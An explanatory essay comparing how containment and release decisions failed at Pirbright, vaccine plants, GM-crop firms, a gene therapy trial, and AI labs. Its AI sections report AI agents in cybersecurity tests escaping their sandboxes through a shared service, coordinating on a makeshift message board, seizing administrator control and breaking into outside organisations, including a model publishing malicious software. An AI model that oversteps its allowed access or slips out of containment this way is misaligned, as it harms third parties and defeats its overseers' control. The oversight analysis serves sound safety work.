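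Heavy rain may have brought the virus to the surface, where contractors were working. Personnel Today reported that Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigators found no evidence that Merial had a permit system for digging around its discharge pipe. Lorries carried soil from the site along a lane close to the first infected farm.

Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus was entering the pipe, but the institute's biosafety officer did not know this, even though the institute managed the treatment plant. The official who regulated the site for Defra, the agriculture ministry, knew that live virus was probably in the drains but trusted the final treatment to kill it. Defra never formally referred the overall risk to more senior staff and accepted it as a "tacit risk", according to the *Foot and Mouth Review 2007*, an official review of how the government handled the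 outbreak.

Any of four bodies could have acted. Merial could have sterilised its liquid waste with heat, the institute could have repaired the pipes, and the research council that owned the site could have paid for new ones. Defra could have suspended the laboratories' licences until one of them acted. Instead they had been exchanging letters since 2003 about the cost, the design and how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for. Hilary Benn, the minister in charge of Defra, later told MPs that the site had received £31 million and that the drains had not come up in discussions of how to spend it. Merial and the institute were still debating who would pay for new pipes, according to the Select Committee on Environment, Food and Rural Affairs' *Minutes of Evidence*.

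The formal rules let Merial and the institute rely on each other to make the waste safe. Merial's licence called for chemical treatment that made the virus non-infectious. But in a 2004 letter, Defra told Merial that it considered the treated waste potentially contaminated until the institute's plant had sterilised it. After the outbreak, HSE concluded that Merial had met its duty to pre-treat the waste, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). Merial could therefore do what its regulator expected and still send live virus into a leaking pipe.

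Defra's routine inspections did not test any part of the facilities. A separate agency inspected Merial's vaccine production, and the two did not exchange reports. Defra was also the institute's main customer, and Merial's site director was also its lead biosafety officer, so both had reasons to be lenient with the people they were checking. Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulation of such laboratories, concluded that an independent regulator would have made sure the drains worked. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* records the reply of Defra's Nick Coulson that the site's management was responsible for biosecurity. Management did have that duty, but Defra knew about the drains and could have suspended the licences.

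On 6 November 2007 the government renewed Merial's licence on condition that Merial and the institute agreed how to share information. Sixteen days later, the minister announced that a faulty valve at Merial had let live virus into the shared drains again. The system contained the virus this time, but Merial and the institute had not made the required agreement, and the institute said nobody had told it that Merial was producing vaccine again.

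### Releases from vaccine plants in Belgium and China

On 2 September 2014, GSK's vaccine factory at Rixensart in Belgium released about 45 litres of liquid containing live poliovirus, which passed through the local sewage works into the river Lasne. GSK initially attributed the release to human error during production, as the Belgian government reported in *liquide contaminé rejeté par le site GSK de Rixensart* (news.belgium.be, 2014). If one mistake was enough to cause the release, no later barrier at the factory stopped the liquid, and only GSK could have installed one.

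The factory accidentally released about ten trillion infectious poliovirus particles, according to Bandyopadhyay, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Facility-Associated Release of Polioviruses into Communities*. Duizer (2015), in *Laboratory analysis of environmental samples taken following the reported release*, reported no poliovirus in the available samples and no spread in two Dutch communities with low vaccination rates. These findings are reassuring about the consequences of the accident, but they don't show that the factory's containment was adequate.

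In a later accident at the same site, in July 2018, a tube came loose overnight and spilled about 20 litres of live poliovirus. GSK disinfected and closed the area, took swabs a week later and let people back in without protective equipment before it had the results. Forty-five people had entered by 3 August, when one swab appeared to be positive. Sciensano's *Primary Risk Assessment Polio incident GSK* (2018) reports that the regional health agency learned of the spill from an anonymous caller on 8 August. GSK informed the federal authorities the same day. Later tests found no virus, but for about three weeks the authorities did not know about the spill and so could not question GSK's decision to reopen the area.

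Sampling outside a plant can reduce this dependence on the company. In November 2022, routine environmental sampling around polio facilities in the Netherlands found wild poliovirus. Officials screened all 51 employees with access to that strain, found one who was shedding it, and isolated that employee. They found no further spread (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2023, *Wild poliovirus type 3 (WPV3)-shedding event following detection in environmental surveillance*).

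The Zhongmu Lanzhou plant in China made vaccines against brucellosis, a disease that people usually catch from livestock and that can become chronic. In July and August 2019 it used expired disinfectant, which left live *Brucella* bacteria in its waste gas. The wind carried them to a veterinary research institute. Nobody there seems to have known until late November, when two students tested positive for antibodies. A year later, 10,528 residents of the area had tested positive and 3,244 people had signed compensation agreements, according to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*. A positive test does not always mean illness, and only one of the first 181 people at the institute who tested positive had symptoms.

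The plant's staff were in the best position to prevent the release, since they could have checked the disinfectant's expiry date or tested the exhaust for live bacteria. The danger was also known. *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?* reports that more than thirty years earlier, poor disinfection and a ventilation failure had led to infections among workers at a plant in Gerona, Spain, that made a similar vaccine. In December 2020, a year after the discovery in Lanzhou, *Brucella* infected workers at another Chinese vaccine company, in Chongqing. *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* reports that staff there had handled live bacteria in the open without protective covers.

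Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counted 70 reported leaks since 1901. They examined seven closely, including those at Pirbright and Lanzhou, and found that earlier safety concerns or incidents were a recurring feature. Such concerns are easier to find after an outbreak, and laboratories that never have a leak probably receive complaints too. A warning alone therefore cannot predict an accident, but it can show that someone had the chance to prevent one.

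### What OpenAI assumed about its sandboxes

OpenAI authorised the cybersecurity test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It wanted to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit software flaws, so it ran them without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It did not authorise the agents to use the open internet, work with agents on other tasks or enter another company's computers.

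The company assumed it could let agents install software without giving them access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the sandboxes had no direct connection, but many could reach a shared internal service that fetched software from outside, and many used the same password for it. This service connected the contained area to the outside world, much as the drains did at Pirbright.

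The test itself made matters worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to forbidden methods.

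OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or why it mattered |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using the shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
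| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt it and blocked the known weakness, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these signs. The break-in began on 11 July, two weeks after staff had let the test continue. Their decision may have been understandable, since an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, and an alert can look like a sign that the test is working. But the people who handled the July outage didn't know what others in the company had learned in May and June. They fixed the weakness they knew about and restarted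 the tests, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI then discovered its own role partly by chance. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them while responding to the break-in, a detail from an OpenAI talk that Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

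There is little independent evidence about the earlier decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That includes the agents' behaviour during the break-in but not the decision of 27 June. The main evidence for that decision is OpenAI's own account. It is credible because it embarrasses the company, but it doesn't identify who gave the advice or explain why they gave it.

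### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, Reuters reported.

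A misconfigured test resembles the expired disinfectant at Lanzhou because in both cases an intended safeguard does not work in practice. A company can catch such errors by checking the environment immediately before each run, for instance by trying to connect to an outside address from inside the sandbox. These checks take little effort, but someone has to repeat them whenever a researcher changes the setup.

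Anthropic temporarily stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Greek trade publication Infocom reported that Anthropic later began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet, two weeks before OpenAI announced a similar change.

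### Monitoring, alerts and the rule for pausing

Before July, OpenAI focused its chain-of-thought monitoring more on employees' use of coding agents than on research runs like the one that led to the break-in. The company has since extended monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. Classifiers check the model's activity at every token, a small unit of text, and send possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The investigators look for behavior such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

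OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone met these targets, and for longer if the system was slow to detect the problem. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when on-call staff do not respond.

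The pause rule addresses what went wrong in June more directly than the faster alerts do. On 27 June, an alert worked and staff found its source, but they let the test continue. If the system had rated that alert as severe, the new rule would have required staff to pause the test unless they had a conclusive reason not to.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so its claim is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of failure.

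Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated that it requires 20 per cent more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model. That would add about $20 million to every $100 million the company spends on running its models. A competitor that did not monitor its agents could run a fifth more of them for the same money. OpenAI also said that its stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

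### Training without the live internet

On 20 September another OpenAI model reached the internet through a misconfiguration, and the company suspended training for the rest of the month. It then announced that its most advanced models would train without access to the open internet. They will instead use an indexed collection of saved web pages and simulated websites, according to Infocom. Before adopting this plan, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their own sandboxes, and the agents found a series of weaknesses.

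People who work on these systems had warned that isolation would be difficult. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did it alone.

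Saved web pages avoid part of this problem, because the researchers can stay connected to the internet while the models are disconnected. But the sandboxes in July had no direct internet access either, and the agents got out through a service that had it. The new collection will keep agents contained only if the system that serves the pages has no internet connection that they can use. It is also uncertain whether models will learn as well from saved and simulated pages as from the live web.

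### Approving each run with a safety case

After the break-in, OpenAI paused research workloads in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then assessed each workload before letting it resume. Its September proposal would make such approvals stricter by requiring structured documentation, and ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

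The main claim of a safety case for restarting the hacking test on 7 July would have been that agents could not affect any computer outside the test. The team would have needed evidence that the sandboxes held, that the shared service could not carry other traffic, and that someone would notice and stop a violation. But in May and June, agents had used the service to reach the internet and staff had let one such test continue, which contradicted all three points. A reviewer who knew this would probably have refused to let the test restart.

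But the people who led the July response did not know about the message board, and a safety case they wrote might still have looked convincing. The method therefore depends on incident records that the people writing and reviewing a safety case can search. It also helps if the reviewer comes from outside the team that wants the run to go ahead, as the biosafety committee does in principle for a laboratory experiment.

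A written safety case might have helped at Pirbright too. Merial relied on the later treatment, the institute did not know how much live virus it was receiving, and Defra trusted the caustic soda. Anyone combining these assumptions into one argument would have had to show that the pipes did not leak. The *Foot and Mouth Review 2007* found that no one had taken this overall view.

### Models that stay inside the company

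The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. The Preparedness Framework's rule for reviewing internal agents may not have covered it either. That rule applies only to agents substantially more capable than earlier systems, and OpenAI described this model as comparable in scale to Sol. The model was also taking tests rather than doing the company's work.

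OpenAI now requires a safety review before internal deployment, which is useful, but the July break-in happened during research, before a model would reach that review. A biosafety committee sets containment before the first experiment, and an AI company needs to make an equivalent decision before it first gives a model tools. In its August plan, OpenAI goes some way towards this by extending tests for unwanted behaviour to models that stay inside the company, including those used only to train other models, and by promising thresholds at which staff must intervene during training.

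Isolation is much harder once internal deployment begins. An agent that fixes the company's software needs access to the company's code, and one that runs experiments needs passwords and computing power. So the company has to rely more on narrow permissions, monitoring and approval of individual actions. In OpenAI's coding product, for example, a second model can review any action that needs extra permission and either block a risky step or prompt the user to confirm it.

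Research models often run without such protections. After the break-in, OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software from its coding product. The agents' tendency to attack computers outside the test was less than 1 per cent of what it had been with the sparser instructions that OpenAI gives research models. These are OpenAI's own preliminary figures, but they suggest that the same model can be far more dangerous in the developer's research environment than in a product for customers.

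The company also has to decide who can halt a model that its own engineers depend on. At OpenAI on 27 June, that decision depended on the advice of whoever was on call. In August OpenAI said that its revised incident plan would specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, contact affected outsiders and approve a restart.

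## The decision to release an organism or a gene therapy

A company that wants to sell an engineered crop, insect or gene therapy must eventually release it deliberately. It usually starts small, with a plot it can dig up or a few patients it can watch closely. Regulators decide whether each step meets the law they enforce, while the company chooses which product to put forward, where to test it, how to keep it separate, and when and where to sell it. In agriculture, some of the most costly mistakes came from choices that regulators had left to the company.

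### From the greenhouse to the seed catalogue

Suppose a seed company has engineered maize to make a protein that kills caterpillars and, after growing the first plants in a greenhouse, wants to test them outdoors. In the United States, it generally needs authorisation from the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). APHIS either issues a permit with conditions for that trial or accepts a notification, a faster route for lower-risk plants that meet preset standards. Because this maize makes its own pesticide, a trial on more than ten acres also needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

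Field trials are outdoors, so the company relies on distance and timing to contain the crop. It may leave bare ground around the plot, plant border rows to catch pollen, and keep the plot a set distance from other maize. The next season it must destroy any volunteers, which are plants that sprout from seed left behind. According to GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), USDA recorded 712 violations or potential violations between January 2003 and August 2007, and 98 of them involved a possible release into the environment. Animals were involved in 33 of these and the weather in 17. Some escaped plants persist for years. In July 2014 APHIS learned of engineered wheat growing at a Montana research station where trials had ended in 2003, according to APHIS's *Noncompliance History*.

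From 2005 to 2007, inspectors found non-compliance in about 4 per cent of the permits and 2 per cent of the notification trials they checked. These low rates are better evidence that companies followed procedures than that nothing escaped, because inspectors looked at records and fields but did not routinely test neighbouring plants for engineered genes, and developers themselves reported most of the known incidents.

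The company also writes a stewardship plan for keeping track of the plant from the first trial to the last sale. The plan covers measures such as seed labelling, machinery cleaning, contracts with growers and recalls. A single labelling error can make the plan fail. Syngenta, a seed and pesticide company, mislabelled some containers and, as a result, bred and sold an unapproved maize, Bt10, as an approved one, Bt11. Farmers may have planted it on 37,000 acres between 2001 and 2004. EPA cut Syngenta's fine by three-quarters, to $1.5 million, partly because the company had disclosed the mistake. Reducing fines in this way rewards companies for disclosing mistakes but also gives them less financial reason to prevent them.

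To sell the seed without further permits, the company petitions APHIS for "nonregulated status". EPA must separately register the pesticide in the plant. FDA reviews the company's food-safety assessment only if the company asks, but in FDA's experience companies do ask before they sell.

| Step | What regulators decide | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial | Whether it may go ahead, and on what conditions | The site, the contractors and how much margin to add |
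| Approval | Plant pest risk (APHIS), pesticide safety (EPA) and questions about food safety (FDA) | When to apply, and for which uses |
| Sale | Any limits attached to the approval | The launch date, the sales area, the growers' contracts and whether to wait for foreign approvals |

### American rules after the 2024 ruling

APHIS has returned to the rules it used before 2020. A 2020 rule had replaced its petition system and exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could also produce, but a federal court in California struck down that rule on 2 December 2024. Judge James Donato wrote that APHIS had argued for more than a decade that it should also use its powers over noxious weeds, then adopted a rule that did the opposite without mentioning its earlier concerns. He also found that APHIS had ignored evidence against the scientific premise of the breeding exemption. Companies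 had used the 2020 rule to exempt at least 99 engineered plants, according to Informa Markets' *New court ruling overturns USDA rule on genetic engineering in plants*.

The court ruling that vacated APHIS's 2020 biotechnology regulations restored the earlier ones. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, the agency restarted permits in January 2025, notifications in February and petitions in March, and its decisions under the 2020 rule remain valid. A company that received an exemption before the ruling therefore keeps it, while a competitor with a similar plant may have to petition.

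Under the restored rules, a plant can need a permit because of how its developer made it. Many developers use *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant disease, to carry new genes into a crop. They first remove the genes that cause the disease, but the crop is still regulated because *Agrobacterium* is a listed plant pest. A petition to deregulate the crop must describe how the new plant differs from the old one and include reports from every field test. *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the petition must also include any unfavourable information the company knows of, or state that there is none. The public then has 60 days to comment.

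APHIS's review of engineered plants focuses narrowly on plant pest risk. In March 2026 it deregulated a Bayer maize because the plant was "unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than the unmodified comparator", as Mondaq's *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered For Insect Resistance* (2026) reports. In November it reached the same conclusion in draft about a soybean that Mozza Foods has engineered to make casein, a group of proteins in cow's milk. Caseins are a common cause of milk allergy, so the beans could endanger people with that allergy if they got into ordinary soy products. Since a plant pest assessment does not address that danger, preventing it depends on FDA's review and on how well Mozza and its growers keep the beans separate from other soy.

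The rules may change again. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) says decades of reviews have revealed no distinct kind of plant pest risk in engineered plants and microbes, and asks whether to regulate them under the department's general plant pest rules instead. *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a comment posted by the Weed Science Society of America, urges APHIS to keep the present system until it has an equally transparent replacement, and to protect international trade. American companies and farmers have lost more money over trade than over anything else.

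### StarLink, a feed crop that reached people

Aventis CropScience developed StarLink, a maize with an insecticidal protein called Cry9C. The EPA licensed it in May 1998 for animal feed, industrial uses and growing more seed, but withheld approval for human food because Cry9C shared several properties with known food allergens, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Aventis chose to sell under the limited licence rather than wait until it had resolved the allergy question. It had another company, Garst, produce and market the seed.

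The plan relied on farmers and grain elevators, the depots that buy and store grain, to keep StarLink out of the food supply. But maize pollen drifts between fields, elevators pool grain from many farms, and StarLink kernels look like any others. In September 2000 a laboratory working for a coalition of campaigners found StarLink in taco shells from a shop. Companies recalled more than 300 products. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported an estimate by John Wichtrich of Aventis that 430 million bushels of stored maize contained some StarLink, mostly from the 1999 harvest. That was far more than the roughly 50 million bushels of StarLink that licensed farmers grew in 2000, and the mixing had begun a year before anybody noticed.

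Farmers who had never planted StarLink lost money when prices and exports fell. One group of economists estimated that producers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue, and another study found that maize prices fell 6.8 per cent for a year. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since 6.8 per cent of that year's $15.2 billion crop would be about $1 billion. Aventis agreed to compensate farmers, elevators and food processors. Recalls, buybacks and lawsuits cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's agriculture college.

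Beyond Pesticides' *$9 Million Settlement in Bioengineered Corn Suit Approved* (2002) reports that some consumers blamed StarLink maize for allergic reactions and shared a $9 million settlement. The settlement does not show that the maize caused the reactions, and federal investigators found no sign of an allergy to Cry9C in blood from people who had reported them. EPA nonetheless stopped approving insecticidal crops for feed alone, so companies could no longer choose to release such a crop only as feed.

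### ProdiGene and the corn left standing

ProdiGene, a small Texas company, grew maize that made proteins for medicines. After its 2001 trials, farmers planted soybeans on the same land. In 2002 APHIS inspectors found volunteer maize flowering in the soybeans at two sites. At the Iowa site, regulators had 155 acres of surrounding maize destroyed, according to BioCentury's *More pharming violations reported* (2002).

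At the second site, in Nebraska, APHIS told ProdiGene to remove the volunteer maize plants before the soybean harvest. The harvest went ahead with maize still in the field, and the beans went to a grain elevator that mixed them with 500,000 bushels of other soybeans. APHIS and the company stopped the beans there, and USDA destroyed them, so none reached consumers. ProdiGene had used a food crop to make a drug and relied on people clearing the field by hand a year later, and APHIS assumed that its instruction would be enough.

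Without admitting or denying a violation, ProdiGene agreed to pay a $250,000 penalty and to reimburse USDA about $3 million for the soybeans and the clean-up. Taxpayers in effect lent the small company the money to cover its mistake, since it owed no interest and did not have to make its first payment until 2004, according to *USDA gives biotech violator kid gloves treatment* by CSPI, a consumer group that obtained the documents.

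After the penalty, inspectors again found volunteers at a 2004 trial, this time in a neighbouring sorghum field as well. Someone had also baled oats for animal feed from the zone around the plot that was meant to be bare. In 2007 ProdiGene promised that neither it nor its successors would ever apply for another field trial. GAO counted six releases into the food and feed supply between 2000 and 2008, and ProdiGene's was the only one that a government inspection caught. USDA now inspects trials of drug-producing crops more often, up to seven times for each permit.

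### LibertyLink rice and a cause nobody found

In July 2006 Bayer told USDA that it had found traces of LLRICE 601, an experimental rice that had never been marketed, in a popular conventional variety. Bayer had acquired LLRICE 601, which tolerates its Liberty herbicide, when it bought StarLink's developer in 2002. Both varieties had grown between 1999 and 2001 at a research station linked to Louisiana State University, where breeders also worked on seed for ordinary farms. The developers had assumed that the station kept the varieties separate enough, and that a line they had not brought to market would stay there.

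Investigators later found a second Bayer rice in a variety sold by BASF. They never established how either line got into commercial rice, and APHIS took no action against Bayer for lack of evidence. In November 2006, three months after announcing the contamination, USDA deregulated LLRICE 601 on the grounds that it closely resembled an approved rice. FDA saw no danger to health from either line.

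Foreign buyers did not have to agree. Japan banned American long-grain rice, and the European Union, which had bought up to a tenth of US long-grain exports, imposed testing rules that effectively ended the trade. Greenpeace published an estimate that the worldwide cost was between $741 million and $1.285 billion. It campaigns against engineered crops, so it had a reason to overestimate, but the courts also treated the losses as large. An Arkansas jury awarded a group of farmers $42 million in punitive damages, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2011. That year Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle claims by rice growers in several states.

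USDA could not have imposed a fine anywhere near that large. When the Scotts Company let an engineered grass escape from its trials in Oregon and broke the rules at sites in 19 states, USDA fined it $500,000, the most the law allowed. A company weighing the cost of wider isolation distances would have had far more to fear from farmers' lawsuits than from a USDA fine. But a lawsuit comes years after the loss, and growers who cannot trace the contamination to a developer may recover nothing.

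### Viptera and the missing Chinese approval

USDA deregulated Syngenta's Viptera maize in April 2010, and Syngenta sold it to American farmers for planting in 2011. The company had applied to China for import approval in March 2010 but had not received it. Syngenta alone decided whether to wait, because American regulators do not make sales conditional on a foreign government's approval.

Syngenta assumed that China would approve its Viptera maize before the lack of approval became a problem. China had bought little American maize until then, and other large importers had already accepted Viptera. Industry stewardship guidelines called for approval in key export markets before a launch, but let companies decide which markets were key. China's purchases of American maize then grew quickly.

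Court records show that Syngenta had a clear warning before the first harvest. In the summer of 2011 Bunge, a large grain trader, announced that its elevators would not take Viptera because China had not approved it. Syngenta sued to make Bunge accept the grain, but a federal judge in Iowa refused to order it to. Syngenta kept selling the seed. In April 2012 its chief executive, Michael Mack, told investors that he expected China's approval within days, but China did not approve Viptera until December 2014.

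China began rejecting American cargoes in November 2013. The National Grain and Feed Association, which represents grain traders, estimated that the disruption cost the US industry up to $2.9 billion. Syngenta blamed the fall in prices on a record harvest and argued that it had no duty to hold back a lawful product. It also made the reasonable point that farmers with insect damage wanted the seed and a foreign ministry's delay was denying it to them. But farmers who planted other maize received the lower price without benefiting from the seed.

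A federal judge in Kansas let farmers argue that Syngenta had been negligent in how and when it launched the seed. In June 2017 a jury awarded Kansas growers $217.7 million. That September, during a second trial in Minnesota, Syngenta settled the farmers' claims nationally for $1.51 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The verdict means that a company may have to defend the timing of a launch in court, even when every American regulator has approved the product.

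Farmers, traders and the companies lost money in all four cases, but nobody has shown that any of the crops made a person ill. GAO found no evidence of harm to human or animal health from any of the six releases it examined, though it found that the agencies had no coordinated programme for monitoring engineered crops after sale. There was little reason to expect illness from LibertyLink or Viptera, because regulators had reviewed the new proteins. The evidence is less reassuring for StarLink, which people ate before anyone had settled whether it could cause allergic reactions, and for ProdiGene's maize, which was stopped one step before it reached the food supply.

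### Oxitec's mosquitoes, one stage at a time

Insects can fly away, so they are harder to contain than seeds, which a company can store while it waits for approval. Oxitec, a British company, breeds *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue, with a gene that kills its young unless they receive the antibiotic tetracycline. The company raises the insects on tetracycline and releases only males, which do not bite. They mate with wild females, and most of the offspring die.

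Oxitec first tested the insects in the laboratory, then released a small number on Grand Cayman in 2009 to see whether its males could compete for mates. The next year it released about 3.3 million and reported that the local population fell by 80 per cent compared with an untreated area. Trials in Malaysia and Brazil followed. Each stage depended on the results of the one before, and the company could stop releasing males if the results were bad.

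GeneWatch UK, a campaign group, was among the early critics of how Oxitec had sought consent. It complained that few people outside Grand Cayman knew of the first releases until the company announced results, and that residents had not had a proper say. Oxitec replied that it had worked with the island's mosquito control agency, which had informed the public. FDA cleared a trial at Key Haven, Florida, in 2016, but most of the neighbourhood's voters opposed it in a non-binding ballot. Voters across the county supported releases, but the local mosquito control board did not go ahead at Key Haven.

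In 2019 researchers led by Yale scientists reported in *Scientific Reports* that wild mosquitoes in Jacobina, Brazil, carried genes from Oxitec's strain, and suggested that the mixed population might be hardier. Oxitec replied that it had always said a few per cent of offspring would survive, and that the genes came from the strain's ordinary ancestry, not the engineered insert. The journal later published an expression of concern about how the article had presented its findings. The researchers had good evidence of interbreeding but none that the hybrids were hardier.

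By then Oxitec had a new strain, in which the gene kills only female offspring. Males survive and pass the gene on for some generations until it dies out. The new strain requires fewer releases, but the engineered gene stays in the wild longer by design. EPA, which had taken over from FDA as the regulator, approved a trial in May 2020. State officials and the Florida Keys mosquito board also had to agree, and releases began in April 2021. Critics had warned that tetracycline from farms or sewage might keep females alive, so EPA barred releases near likely sources of the drug.

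After releasing nearly five million mosquitoes over about seven months, Oxitec reported that every female that inherited the gene had died before adulthood and that the gene had disappeared from the test sites within about three months. The company's own results supported its account of how the insects work, but the trial was too small to show whether the wild population fell, and critics were right that it could not show whether fewer people caught dengue. Testing that would take a much larger release, and the earlier stages used to justify it would provide little evidence about rare effects that appear only at scale.

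### The first human dose

For a gene therapy, the first release is its first use in a person. The sponsor, usually the company that owns the therapy, decides that its animal data justify a trial, proposes a starting dose and sends FDA an application. FDA then has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the sponsor may proceed without explicit approval.

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must also approve the trial. It checks whether the risk is reasonable relative to the possible benefit and whether the consent form tells volunteers what they need to know. Where the NIH Guidelines apply, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) must approve the work at the trial site before anyone enrols. An ethics committee can judge the risk to patients from a distance, but an IBC needs to know the building and the staff, according to NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research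 Landscape*, the summary of a 2001 conference. Any of these bodies can prevent the first dose, but they all rely on what the sponsor and the investigators report.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. The trial tested safety and was not expected to benefit him. On 13 September doctors infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

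The trial had passed every review. The FDA then found that the investigators had not properly reported serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers that should have led them to pause the trial. They had dosed Gelsinger although his ammonia level that day was above the protocol's limit, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of similar viruses. The university disputed parts of this account. In 2005 it paid more than $500,000 to settle the government's claims, without admitting fault.

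James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company called Genovo. It supplied about a fifth of the institute's budget in exchange for rights to its discoveries, and both Wilson and the university held shares in it. The university had examined this conflict of interest beforehand and kept Wilson from recruiting or treating patients. The consent form told volunteers that Wilson, the university and Genovo had a financial interest in success.

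There is no evidence that anyone dosed Gelsinger for money, and ambition or haste could explain the same lapses. But the case does show that disclosing financial interests achieved little. A volunteer who reads that a scientist owns shares can't tell whether they affected the decision to continue after a bad result. The review committees could have told, but they did not have the full reports. Similar trials also had incomplete reporting. When NIH asked about them after Gelsinger's death, researchers disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported promptly.

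In 2000 the American Society of Gene Therapy told its members that anyone who selects patients, obtains their consent or manages their care in a trial should hold no shares in the trial's sponsor. A university can follow that rule by choosing a doctor who holds no shares in the sponsor, but a company cannot remove its interest in the result of its own trial. In many trials the company therefore appoints a data monitoring board of outside experts, who see the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. The company chooses and pays these experts, and it usually decides whether to follow their advice.

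## The decision to release an AI model

A gene therapy company has to give the FDA 30 days to object before it treats its first patient. An American AI company can launch a model without any regulator's permission, so the last check before release is usually its own review. It also has more release options than a drug company does. It can sell one version of a model to security firms and another to the public, refuse certain requests, or tighten a filter the day after launch.

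### From test results to launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after confirming that the model was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had to pass a test of alignment, which is how well a model does what people intend, before staff could use it for their own work. Testers also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from staff use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it would replace. Such a comparison can show that a model behaves better than the last one, but the company still has to decide whether that is good enough.

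Next, people and automated attackers test the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to do forbidden work. OpenAI repeats the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds to check that the old weaknesses are still closed, then starts a new round with its latest attackers. It also tests how a model reacts to being refused. In one set of simulated office tasks, after an automated reviewer rejected a command, the model could stop, look for a safer method, try much the same command again, or exploit a poor configuration to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

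Staff collect the results in the model's published system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data, internal use, jailbreaks, health advice, deception of users and how easily people can monitor the model. It also has sections on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. OpenAI published the card on launch day, so an outside expert who spotted a flaw in it would have been too late to influence the release.

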